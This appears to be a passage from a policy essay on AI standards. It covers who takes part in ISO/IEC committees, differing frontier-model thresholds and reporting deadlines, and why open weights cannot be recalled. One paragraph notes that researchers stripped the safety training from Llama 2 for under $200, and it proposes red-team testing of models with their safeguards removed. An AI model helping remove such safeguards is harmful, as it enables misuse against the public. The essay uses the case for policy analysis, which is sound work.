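Only 39 of ISO's roughly 170 members are participating members of the ISO/IEC committee on AI. About a quarter of ISO's members, mostly from small or poor countries, have a cheaper membership that normally carries no vote on standards. By contrast, Kerry reports that representatives of EU countries hold a majority of the secretariat positions in ISO, IEC and their committees and working groups. A secretariat organises meetings and circulates drafts, but it has no extra vote.

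Attending standards meetings is expensive for a poor country. If it sends two engineers to two meetings a year, at $4,000 per person for each trip, it will spend $48,000 on travel over three years for one standard, before paying their salaries. The committee works on dozens of standards at once, so the country would have to choose one or two. ISO also charges for the finished text, about 200 Swiss francs in the case of ISO/IEC 42001. A company like Google can easily afford all this. A bigger obstacle may be finding two engineers who understand frontier models and don't already work for a foreign company.

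If these countries do not take part, a standard may protect their people poorly. The government institutes found that safeguards vary in strength with the language, so a committee that works in English may approve a test that misses weaknesses in Swahili or Telugu.

Getting more countries to vote is not enough. In the weeks before the first vote on Microsoft's Office Open XML format, around ten countries joined the committee as participating members, and most of them voted for it. They were entitled to join, but they had little time to study the 6,000-page specification, and critics suspected that Microsoft's local partners had encouraged them to join. Because every participating member has one vote, a company can gain as much by persuading officials in a small country as in a large one.

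Money for preparation would therefore be more useful than money for travel alone. Two UN agencies have run a fund since the early 2000s to help poorer countries take part in writing international food standards. At first the fund mostly paid for travel, but later its money went towards strengthening the national committees that prepare a country's position. ISO also pairs members from poorer countries with more experienced ones. Kerry suggests grants from foundations, free read-only access to important standards, and new bodies to represent people who can't attend. Several African countries could also share a small team of AI testers to advise each national standards body before it votes.

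### One model under several definitions

Countries that agree on a rule may still apply it to different models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶, and most of the law's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but would not count as a frontier model in California. The NSA's classified test of cyber abilities might or might not cover it. The World Internet Conference also defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no computing threshold, so its definition changes as the technology improves.

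Reporting deadlines differ too. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If someone stole the weights of a model sold in both places, the developer would have to classify the theft under both sets of rules while still trying to contain it.

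Legislators are unlikely to give up their definitions, partly because each one is a political compromise about whom to regulate. A terminology standard could still reduce the confusion by separating facts from legal labels. Developers everywhere would record the same facts, such as the number of training operations, test scores and the time they discovered an incident, and each government would apply its own threshold to that record. A developer could file every report by the shortest deadline, although regulators would have to accept that early reports contain mistakes.

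### Models nobody can recall

A regulator can order a company to stop offering a model through its website, but if the company has published the weights, people who downloaded them can keep running the model on their own computers. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's requests to remove copies could not undo the leak. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

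The safeguards can also be removed. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If a later model proved able to help someone make a biological weapon, its developer could publish a safer version, but criminals would have no reason to switch.

The country with the weakest rules is unusually important. Suppose developers in 20 countries could build a dangerous model, and 19 of those countries required a test before anyone published the weights. A developer in the remaining country could publish the weights without a test, and people in all 20 could download them. The other 19 governments could punish companies that used the model and ask hosting services to remove it. That would slow its spread but do little to stop people who already had a copy.

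Supporters of open models have good reasons to oppose a ban. Outsiders can examine published weights without asking the developer's permission. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patients' records abroad. For a country with no frontier developer, an open model may be the only advanced AI that a foreign government can't switch off.

A workable standard would therefore concentrate on the decision to publish a model's weights. Developers could first offer the model through their own servers for several months, so that they could still withdraw it, and publish the weights only if no serious danger appeared. Before publication, outside testers would remove the safeguards and see what the model could then do. Developers would keep the weights of the few models that failed private. Governments would need agreement only from countries whose developers can build models that capable. These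 countries are still few, but they include the United States and China. China might well object, because its companies have gained many foreign users by publishing weights. Poorer countries would also have little reason to support the standard unless someone offered them another way to use the private models.
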